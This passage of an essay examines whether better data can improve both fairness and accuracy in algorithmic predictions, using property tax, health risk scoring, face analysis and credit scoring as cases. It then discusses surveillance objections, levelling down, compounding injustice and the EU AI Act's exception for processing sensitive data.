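The log coefficient is that covariance divided by the variance of log prices, minus 1. Solving for the covariance in each model and subtracting gives the formula. (Smith and colleagues print the middle term with the opposite sign, but their own derivation gives the version above.)

Suppose log prices have a variance of 0.25 and all three models below get the average price right.

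| Model | Variance of predictions | Squared error | Log coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, with scattered errors | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Cautious model, with predictions close to the average | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.52 |
| Better-informed model | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The cautious model is more accurate than the current one but more regressive, because it pulls its estimates towards the average, overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones. The better-informed model is both more accurate and less regressive than the current one. Its predictions vary less than the current model's, which alone would make it more regressive, but its gain in accuracy outweighs this effect.

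The formula also implies that joint gains in fairness and accuracy are easier to achieve for property tax than discussions of a trade-off usually suggest. Suppose a model makes the best possible prediction from its variables, which is the average log price of all homes with the same recorded values. Its log coefficient then equals minus its squared error divided by the variance of log prices. For such models, any new variable that improves accuracy, measured by squared error, must also improve fairness, measured by the log coefficient, and vice versa. Real models only approximate this, and Smith and colleagues' main results use average percentage error and the price-related differential, which are less exactly related. Even so, near-unanimous joint gains are less surprising for property tax than they would be if fairness were measured by, for example, demographic parity.

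### Two simulations of better property data

In the first simulation, Smith and colleagues built two linear models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three facts about each home, usually chosen from building quality, size, number of stories and year built. The other added all the other facts available for that county, between 1 and 12. Both also used the date of sale. The team trained the models on earlier sales and tested them on those from the most recent year.

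With the richer data, accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 of 2,059 counties. Both improved in 907 of these, or 44% of all counties. The other county had a trade-off, which may be a false positive given the number of counties tested. In the remaining 1,151 counties, at least one of the two changes was too small to distinguish from chance.

The second simulation started from counties' actual assessments. The baseline was a random forest that predicted price from the county's assessed value and the date of sale. The alternative added census data on the neighbourhood, such as income, education, unemployment and age, but not race. The simulation excluded the 17 states that cap yearly increases in assessed value, because the caps distort assessments. Of the remaining 1,619 counties, 238 had significant changes in both accuracy and fairness, and 229 of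 these improved on both. The other nine, including Washington, DC, and Queens in New York City, had trade-offs.

In 85% of counties, then, adding free census data made no clear difference to at least one of the two measures. This was a fairly demanding test, because the random forest could already correct some of the county's errors without census data. On average, accuracy rose for homes in every fifth of the price range, and most for the cheapest and most expensive fifths.

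Homes that sell may differ from homes that don't. To check, Smith and colleagues picked ten counties at random from those with significant changes and gave more weight to sales in neighbourhoods where few homes had sold. The table shows four of the ten.

| County | Change in average error, in points (unweighted / weighted) | Change in price-related differential (unweighted / weighted) |
|---|---|---|
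| Franklin, Ohio | −4.4 / −11.0 | −0.016 / −0.016 |
| Rankin, Mississippi | −4.8 / −0.6* | −0.035 / −0.024 |
| Cheatham, Tennessee | −2.6 / +0.3* | −0.029 / −0.005* |
| Queens, New York | −0.9 / −1.1 | +0.003 / +0.004 |

*Not statistically significant.

They conclude that weighting does not substantially change the findings. But nine of the ten counties had joint gains before weighting, and only six of those still had significant gains in both measures afterward. The count of 229 may therefore be somewhat too high for the whole housing stock, although ten counties are too few to say by how much.

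Both simulations use sales records from a data broker, which do not fully represent the records that counties hold. They also exclude counties with fewer than 100 sales, where a new model would have the least data to learn from.

The sale price is also an imperfect label. Smith and colleagues cite research in which homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that moving assessments closer to sale prices would still make taxes fairer, because Black and Hispanic residents pay an estimated 10% and 13% more property tax for the same public services. In their simulation, using census data lowered the average assessment in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black. They had no data on the race of individual owners, so some of that reduction may have gone to other residents of those neighbourhoods.

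### Corrections that make assessments less fair

Better data improve both accuracy and fairness only if they correct errors across the whole range of home prices. Property tax appeals, which let owners ask the county to lower an assessment they think is too high, do not do this. Owners of expensive homes have more tax at stake and more resources to make their case. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners of homes in the top fifth of sale prices appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023.

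Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $440,000, and only the second owner appeals. The county corrects that assessment to $400,000. The average error falls from 15% to 10%, but the price-related differential, a measure of regressivity, rises from 1.03 to 1.06 because only the owner of the cheaper home is still paying too much. Smith and colleagues report the difference in appeal rates but not how much appeals changed regressivity.

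Cook County also provides the closest thing to a real-world test of better assessments. It has used a tree-based machine learning model since 2019 and is one of the few offices known to use census data. Since then it has cut taxes for owners in the bottom 70% of the price range by more than a billion dollars, and its assessments now meet the industry standard for uniformity. However, the improvement cannot be credited to data alone, because the model was part of a public overhaul that followed newspaper investigations of the assessor's office. Owners whose homes were undervalued also get more accurate predictions, but they pay more because part of the tax bill shifts to them.

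### Health care: predicting cost instead of illness

The property tax simulations kept the same label and improved the variables. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a system whose main fault was the label. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs, then offer those patients extra help. The algorithm in this study, which affected millions of patients, predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

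Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. Care for one costs $10,000 a year, and care for the other, who has more trouble getting to a doctor, costs $6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly would rank the second patient lower, although both are equally ill. More records or more variables would only make the model better at reproducing this difference.

The bias was visible in the records of patients the system had already scored. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among those the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores.

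The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced patients just above the risk threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which an algorithm would not have in advance, so 46.5% is the share under a selection without the bias, not the result of a retrained model.

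Whether the original algorithm appears biased against Black patients depends on the fairness measure. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm selected them at roughly one and a half times the rate for White patients. Under demographic parity, it would appear to favour them. The bias against them appears only when the comparison accounts for how ill people were.

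The researchers then took their findings to the manufacturer. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The trade publication HealthExec reports that this reduced bias by 84%, measured as the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who have the same score.

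The 84% is a gain in fairness. Whether accuracy also rose depends on the target, just as the results of the experiments with added bias depended on the choice of test labels. A model trained on cost alone should predict cost at least as well as one trained on a mixture, provided both have enough data. The new label therefore probably reduced accuracy in predicting cost, though not by much, because cost and illness are strongly correlated. It should have improved accuracy in predicting illness, which the programme was meant to find. The change is thus a joint gain for a health system that wants to find sick patients, but a trade-off for one that wants to predict spending.

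Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs, so the records may still understate the needs of patients with poor access to care. The 46.5% and 84% figures both come from past records and do not measure how many more Black patients later received help or whether their health improved.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

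In their 2017 audit Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Their test photographs showed members of parliaments, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% were darker-skinned. Other face datasets had as few as 22.5% women and 5.4% darker-skinned people. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were at most 0.8%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. Error rates for darker-skinned women were above 20% for one product and above 34% for the other two.

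The audit named the companies, and all three released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups defined by sex and skin type.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
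|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

These measurements compare commercial products before and after a real change. Error fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women and by up to 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, whose error was already near zero. No group did worse, so the result meets the stricter definition of a joint gain. However, the fall in overall error partly reflects the balanced test set. If darker-skinned women were only 5% of users, Microsoft's improvement for them would lower its overall error by about one point.

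Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's overall error was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, but their errors for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. Neither company made errors on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that the first audit prompted the companies it covered to act, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so how much they improved is unknown.

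The role of data is harder to establish because all three audited companies changed their products privately. IBM and Microsoft emphasised better training data in their announcements. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that Microsoft expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, began new data collection and improved the classifier. Microsoft made these changes together and did not publish the effect of each. The results show that the old errors were avoidable, but not how much of the improvement came from data.

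The face analysis results also show why outside tests matter. The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) reported IBM's statement that it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold. IBM's own version of the test gave an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's audit measured 16.97%, about half the 2017 figure. IBM had counted only predictions made with at least 99% confidence, whereas the audit counted every face the software detected. None of the companies had the audit's photographs during this period, but the published study gave enough detail to build a similar set, so the new versions might do less well on other faces.

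The gains do not necessarily extend to recognising who someone is. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When the task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate. A false match could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead the police to suspect the wrong person. These figures describe software from 2019, not current products. IBM had left the face recognition market by the middle of 2020.

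### Credit scores and thin records

Photographs of under-represented people are relatively easy to collect, but a lender that wants better data on an applicant may find that the data do not exist, because the person has seldom been able to borrow. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this affects US credit scores. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised people, from 2009 to 2017, to property records and to marketing data from which they could estimate race and ethnicity.

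They tested a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, on people who had applied for a mortgage. To include people whom lenders had refused, they looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, in the following two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. The AUC was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for the rest.

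Blattner and Nelson then looked for the cause of the gap in predictive power, using a decomposition similar to that of Chen and colleagues. If the scoring model fitted minority borrowers badly, training a separate model for each group or giving minority borrowers more weight should have narrowed the gap. They tried both with three kinds of model and hundreds of credit variables, and neither made much difference. The gap came mostly from the credit records. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans, short histories, past defaults or only one type of loan, and these differences explained about half the gap.

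The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past defaults. Adding data on payday loans, which traditional credit reports often omit, did not explain it. The evidence suggests that better records cannot remove all of this gap, since some of these borrowers' defaults are inherently harder to predict, perhaps because their incomes are more exposed to recessions.

All of these results describe a score that lenders actually used. To estimate how better information would change lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender that combines a credit score with other information about each applicant. They estimated how risky refused applicants were by using the timing of government exams that check whether banks lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before an exam, and the default rate on those extra loans shows how risky applicants at the margin of approval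 are.

In the model, the standard deviation of random error in the credit score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. When the researchers reduced this error to the level for non-minority applicants without changing anyone's true risk, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half the gap with other applicants. Just under half of the rise came from fewer refusals of applicants worth lending to, so the change in approvals overstates the gain in accuracy.

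For low-income applicants, the same exercise raised approvals by only 0.8 points, though their approval rate also started lower, at about 35% compared with over 50% for those with higher incomes. Better information can raise or lower the number of approvals. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least a 90% chance of repaying. In a pool of 100 similar applicants with an 80% chance, it refuses everyone. If better records show that half have a 96% chance and half a 64% chance, it approves 50. But if the pool's average chance is 92%, the lender starts by approving all 100, and records that split them into halves with chances of 98% and 86% reduce approvals to 50. In the exercise, better scores also led to fewer mistaken approvals of low-income applicants, which offset part of the gain.

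The simulation makes the strong assumptions that lenders earn no profit on average and do not adjust their interest rates, and the estimates rely mainly on refinancing loans. The evidence from bank exams is weaker for low-income borrowers than for other groups. Most importantly, the simulation assumes that the score's extra error disappears without specifying which data would remove it. Fuller credit files would address only the part of the error that comes from thin records, so they would probably close less than half of the approval gap for minority applicants.

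Thin credit records can also persist because someone who is refused a loan cannot build a repayment history, which leaves the next lender with just as little information. Blattner and Nelson compare this to long-term unemployment, where being out of work makes it harder to find work. To end the cycle, people with thin files need more chances to show that they repay, either through new loans or through records of payments that credit reports now leave out. A better algorithm trained on the same files would not end it.

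## Ethical objections to collecting more data, and the replies

Lenders could help people with thin credit files by collecting more data about them. Cooper and Abrams object to this kind of remedy, called "active fairness", in which developers collect extra variables about the group that a model serves badly.

1. Collecting data about people is often surveillance, so developers should not treat it as a neutral technical step.
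2. Some groups already live under more surveillance than others. Cooper and Abrams' US examples include Black activists from Martin Luther King to Black Lives Matter, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, non-white Muslims since 2001, and trans people.
3. Active fairness collects more data from such groups and leaves the privileged group's data alone, so the people the model was failing carry the burden of fixing it.
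4. Fairness measures count a model's mistakes and ignore this burden. A developer can therefore report a joint gain while adding an unfairness that the measure misses.

The last step is clearly right, but the other three hold only for some kinds of data, so how much the objection matters depends on the kind of data being collected.

### What counts as surveillance

Several of the joint gains in earlier sections needed no new information about individuals. The health care algorithm improved when its makers changed what it predicted, using existing medical records. The property tax simulations added facts about buildings and census averages for neighbourhoods. Buying borrowers' files from another lender is much closer to what Cooper and Abrams object to, because those borrowers gave their details to someone else for a different purpose.

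Dutta and colleagues accept that watching whole populations without consent may be an unfair burden. They argue that hiring, lending and health care are different, because people apply willingly to an institution with controls to protect their data. A job applicant would rather have an interview than be judged on a CV alone, and a patient in pain would rather have tests than be sent home.

This reply assumes that the controls work. It also assumes that applicants are free to refuse, which is doubtful when refusing means going without a loan. The reply also applies better to collecting new variables than to collecting new training examples. An applicant who shows a bank her rent records may get a loan because of them, but someone whose file the bank buys as a training example gains nothing unless she later applies there.

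A group that is watched too much in one setting may have too little data in another, which is often where extra data is most needed. Police may stop members of a group more often than other people while lenders know less about them, as Blattner and Nelson found for minority borrowers. That doesn't fully answer Cooper and Abrams, who are concerned with the total burden on a person. Someone the police or immigration authorities already track has more to lose when a bank also builds a file on her, especially if those authorities can obtain it. A bank adds much less to this burden if it keeps rent records within its lending department and deletes them after use than if it sells them.

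### Sharing, pricing and shrinking the burden

Dutta and colleagues also point out that a developer can collect additional variables from everyone. But equal collection may not close the error gap and may even widen it, as the second exam did when it was more informative about the advantaged group. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, gives a reason to collect unequally. Uncertain predictions tend to produce lower true positive rates for groups with lower average outcomes, even when the model ignores group membership. To equalise the errors, a developer must either approve a disproportionate number of people from the lower-scoring group or predict their outcomes more accurately than other people's. Reich calls the second strategy "affirmative information".

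Equal collection also burdens more people when the bank needs more examples. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, 1,000 of them in the smaller group, and needs to survey 150 members of that group. It could survey only those 150, or it could survey 15% of all its customers, which is 1,500 people. The second plan treats the groups alike, but it burdens the smaller group just as much and takes information the bank hardly needs from 1,350 other people. This comes close to levelling down. The plan's main advantage is that nobody feels singled out, which may matter a lot to people with a history of being watched.

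Another reply is to weigh the burden of collecting data against the benefit. Cooper and Abrams describe a method by Bakker and colleagues that assigns a cost to each variable, so that a developer collects a variable only if it is worth the cost. They object that Bakker and colleagues do not make clear where the costs come from, and that each cost is the same for everyone, even though disclosing gender identity, for instance, exposes trans people to discrimination that other people do not face.

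Whether the bank should ask for more data can depend on how much the request burdens each group. Suppose rent records would cut the smaller group's error rate from 30% to 15%, or 30 fewer mistakes among its 200 applicants. If one mistake harms an applicant as much as 20 requests for rent records, this avoids as much harm as 600 requests would cause. The bank needs to make only 200 requests, so it should ask. But if each request is four times as burdensome for this group, because members fear who else will see the records, the 200 requests do as much harm as 800 ordinary ones, and the bank should not ask. A bank that used the average burden across all 1,000 applicants would count the 200 requests as only 320 and go ahead by mistake.

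Nobody has reliable figures for the burdens of data collection, and the best source is probably the people who would bear them. Weighing these burdens numerically against accuracy would also let a large enough gain in accuracy justify any intrusion. Cooper and Abrams suggest that the developer instead decide first how much surveillance is tolerable, and then look for the best model within that limit.

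Another reply is to collect a small set of high-quality variables instead of many weak ones. This is the most attractive reply because it also avoids the estimation error that weak variables add for the smaller group. A bank can test candidate variables on a few hundred paid volunteers and drop those that do not improve its predictions. Volunteers may differ from other applicants, so the bank should check the results again once a variable is in use.

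### A hard case: buying face scans

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that Google was collecting face scans to make face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone work across skin tones, as critics of face analysis had been asking companies to do. Contract workers offered people $5 gift cards for the scans. Several workers told the newspaper that managers had sent them to Atlanta to find homeless people with darker skin, and that they had been told to hurry people past the consent form or present the scan as a game. Google suspended the project.

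This project formally followed much of the advice above, with a stated fairness goal, payment and a consent form. If the workers' accounts are right, it was still exploitative, because people who did not know what they were agreeing to could not consent to it, and $5 mainly persuades people with very little money. Few homeless people were likely to benefit either, since the phone cost about $800.

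Yet without scans of darker-skinned people, the feature would probably have failed more often for darker-skinned buyers, so the aim was defensible even though the method was not. Google could have paid more and recruited people who understood the request, perhaps from among likely customers. The case is a warning about cheap data in particular, because a company that saves money on recruitment may do so at the expense of the people in the dataset.

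### Levelling down

Refusing to collect data also harms people. If a bank could avoid 30 wrong decisions by buying better records and chooses not to, its choice harms those 30 applicants. If the bank still wants a smaller gap in error rates between groups, it may make its predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue against this with the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for calling Black patients high-risk, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, and at some point the false alarms become unacceptable. Many fairness methods then close the remaining gap by finding fewer cancers among White patients, because a method that must equalise two rates while losing as little accuracy as possible will change the least certain predictions in both groups.

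Nobody's cancer is found sooner as a result, and some White patients go untreated. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that only a strict egalitarian, who values equality in itself regardless of its effect on people's welfare, could see this as an improvement. People who give priority to the worst off, or who think everyone should have enough, have no reason to favor it.

They add that levelling down can insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Black and White residents were then treated equally, since nobody could use the pools, but Black residents had learned that the city would rather give up its pools than share them.

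Mittelstadt and colleagues consider two possible justifications, one of which concerns scarce goods. A college that can't afford to fund women's sport as generously as men's may have to cut the men's budget. Accuracy is not scarce in this way, because missing a White patient's cancer does not help a doctor find a Black patient's. If a hospital has only 500 places for follow-up scans, giving fewer to one group does free places for another, but in that case the second group benefits.

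The other justification for levelling down is protest. While courts considered same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, as a temporary step towards extending marriage. A developer could in principle similarly hold back a model's accuracy for its best-served customers until the company improves it for the rest. But this requires a deliberate plan, and most fairness methods level down with no such purpose. A developer could usually apply the same pressure by refusing to release the model, without deliberately giving anyone a worse prediction.

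Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "minimum rate constraints", which require each group to reach a certain level, such as a detection rate of 80%, without requiring equal rates. On census income data, this raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering the men's. The method usually reduced overall accuracy more than an ordinary constraint that left the same gap between groups, because it could not narrow the gap by making the better-off group worse off. They also note that fairness research tends to overlook steps outside the model, such as collecting more data or paying for more screening. For a hospital with the money, these steps are better than either kind of constraint.

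### When an avoidable gap is unjust

Whether the hospital or bank has a duty to spend that money is a harder question. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) propose that a model is "predictively just" only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Their justification is partly historical. Sensors, medical research and censuses have tended to treat advantaged people as the normal case and so work better for them, and models that repeat this pattern help to sustain it.

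By this standard, how serious a gap is depends on whether anyone could have avoided it, what caused it, and how powerful the organisation using the model is. Exam-monitoring software that fails on darker skin because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm is worse than software with an equally large gap that arises innocently. A large technology company has less excuse for a gap than a small contractor. If new data could close a gap without making predictions worse for any group, the gap is avoidable, and leaving it open is an injustice on this view.

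Lazar and Stone's principle has a weakness when developers use it to decide how much data to buy. It weighs gains for one group against losses in performance for another, but leaves out the money spent and the privacy lost in collecting data. Taken literally, it would require a bank to keep buying records for ever smaller gains. Suppose a group's error from limited data is 8 points with 1,000 records and halves each time the number of records quadruples. The next 3,000 people's records remove 4 points, and the 12,000 after that remove only 2. The burden per person stays the same while the benefit per person shrinks to an eighth, so the duty to collect should weaken as the sample grows. The reason to collect more is strong for a bank with 100 records on a group and weak for one with 16,000, so Cooper and Abrams' objection and Lazar and Stone's principle are compatible over much of the range.

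Some philosophers would say that justice applies only to decisions, and that a prediction is a belief, which can be inaccurate but not unjust. Lazar and Stone reply that a decision is often justified by the prediction, so judging the prediction by the decisions it leads to would be circular. They also worry that engineers who build their own idea of a just society into predictions would bypass the people with the authority to decide. They advise testing a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to those people.

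Lazar and Stone agree that some unequal error rates are morally acceptable. The philosopher Brian Hedden devised an idealised case in which a sensible prediction method produces unequal error rates because the mix of risk levels differs between the groups. Lazar and Stone reply that his case has no stakes and no background injustice, and that adding these changes the verdict.

### Accurate data about an unjust world

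Better data can correct inaccurate records about people, but some accurate records describe the results of past wrongs. Eidelson (2021) points out in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that algorithms predict reoffending and missed loan payments far more often for members of disadvantaged groups. Those predictions may be equally accurate for every group.

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes inaccurate data from accurate data that reflect an earlier injustice. If sexist managers give women poor reviews, the employer's data are wrong, and correcting them improves both accuracy and fairness. If poor schools leave some applicants with fewer skills, accurate tests will show the difference, and an employer who rejects those applicants adds a second harm to the first. In the published version, Hellman (2023) writes of the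 second case that "improving the accuracy of data will not mitigate this unfairness".

In Hellman's lending example, Darnell, who is Black, earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender realises that relying on income excludes many people like him, and switches to credit history, health and marital status. Hellman argues that discrimination has probably affected all of these new variables too. She makes the same point about rent and utility payments, which lenders often suggest as a fairer source of information.

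In the first section's example, rent records led the bank to refuse 40 applicants it would otherwise have approved, and 13 of them would have repaid. If these 13 paid their rent late because of discrimination at work, the more accurate model harms them again because of that discrimination. Refusing the other 27, who would have defaulted, may also compound an injustice, but lending to them could have damaged their credit records, so it is less clear that refusal harms them.

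Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, and that other reasons can outweigh it. That reason may change the decision only for applicants who fall just short. She doesn't think lenders should give up using new data to reach people they have excluded. In another of her examples, a life insurer charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die. If only one insurer refused to do this, it would lose customers to cheaper rivals, so Hellman suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

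Critics ask how a lender can know that injustice caused a particular person's low income. Hellman answers that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when the cause is less certain. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the appeal of the principle against compounding injustice comes from a separate duty of proportionality.

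Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think the principle rules out too much. They compare two policing systems. One sends patrols to areas with high recorded crime, while the other uses evenly spread cameras to respond to crimes as they happen. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods whose crime rates reflect past injustice, so both compound that injustice, but the first seems less fair. They argue that this is because past crime locations predict future ones largely as a result of segregation and disinvestment, which concentrated crime in certain places, whereas a camera would still identify an offender in a just society. They propose more caution about punitive uses of evidence that would lose its value without the injustice.

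This test could help a developer choose variables. Rent payments would probably predict loan repayment in a just society, because both depend on money and reliability. A postcode might predict repayment mainly because lenders once refused to serve the area. But the test requires guessing what a just society would look like, and refusing a loan is less clearly punitive than sending in the police. The test also does not answer Hellman's complaint about Darnell, since rent records would pass it.

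Lazar and Stone separate prediction from decision, which makes it possible to use accurate data without ignoring Hellman's point. The bank can keep its forecasts as accurate as possible and then accept somewhat riskier applicants, offer smaller first loans, or ask the government to share the losses. Its managers would at least see what the policy costs, which they could not do if the forecast had been adjusted.

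### Whether to predict at all, and who gains

People who seek a joint gain in fairness and accuracy assume that someone should be making the prediction. Philosophers who write about criminal justice often deny this. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that relying on algorithmic systems without human judgment is procedurally unjust where there is structural injustice. Renée Jorgensen argues that people should be able to anticipate what will count against them and act to avoid it, so the police may not treat traits people did not choose as evidence that they have broken the law. A record of crime in someone's family might make predictions more accurate for every group, but using it would still be unacceptable on this view.

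The fairness of policing algorithms also depends on who benefits from policing, who bears its burdens, and whether they consent. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the debate over racial bias has overshadowed these questions.

Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the same face recognition software can do different harm depending on who uses it. If the police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match may lead to a wrongful arrest. If officials use it to check that migrants are obeying visa conditions, a missed match may look like a violation and lead to deportation. More varied training photographs would reduce both kinds of error, but they would also make it easier to track people. Inquest, a publication on criminal justice, describes AI tools that already monitor social media and track the targets of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

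Suppose the police in one city scan 100,000 people and the software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000, or 100 people. Better data reduce this to 1 in 10,000, or 10 people. If the improvement persuades nine other cities of the same size to adopt the software, there are again 100 wrong matches, and the police now scan a million people. So the value of better data depends on whether poor accuracy was keeping the system out of use. If the police would use it anyway, leaving it inaccurate mostly harms the people it misidentifies. But if they would use it only once it was more accurate, improving it may do more harm than good, and people who object to it have a reason to withhold their data.

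### Sensitive data and European law

A developer cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, published in 2024, created an exception that allowed providers of "high-risk" systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

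The EU has since changed this rule. The European Parliament announced its approval of the amendments in a June 2026 press release, *AI Act* (2026). They were published on 24 July, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), and took effect on 27 July. The exception is now in a new Article 4a, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act's clause on data protection law refers to that article.

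The new exception is broader and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had also proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, as National Law Review reports, and lawmakers restored it.

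Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists some of the conditions. Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be insufficient for the purpose. The developer must limit reuse, apply up-to-date security, and delete the data after correcting the bias.

The permission came before some of the duties because the amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026.

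These conditions meet some of Cooper and Abrams' concerns by limiting how much data the bank collects and how long it keeps the data. But a model's error gap can return when the bank retrains the model or when its customers change. If the bank has deleted its records of ethnicity, it will have to ask people for their ethnicity again to check whether the gap has returned.
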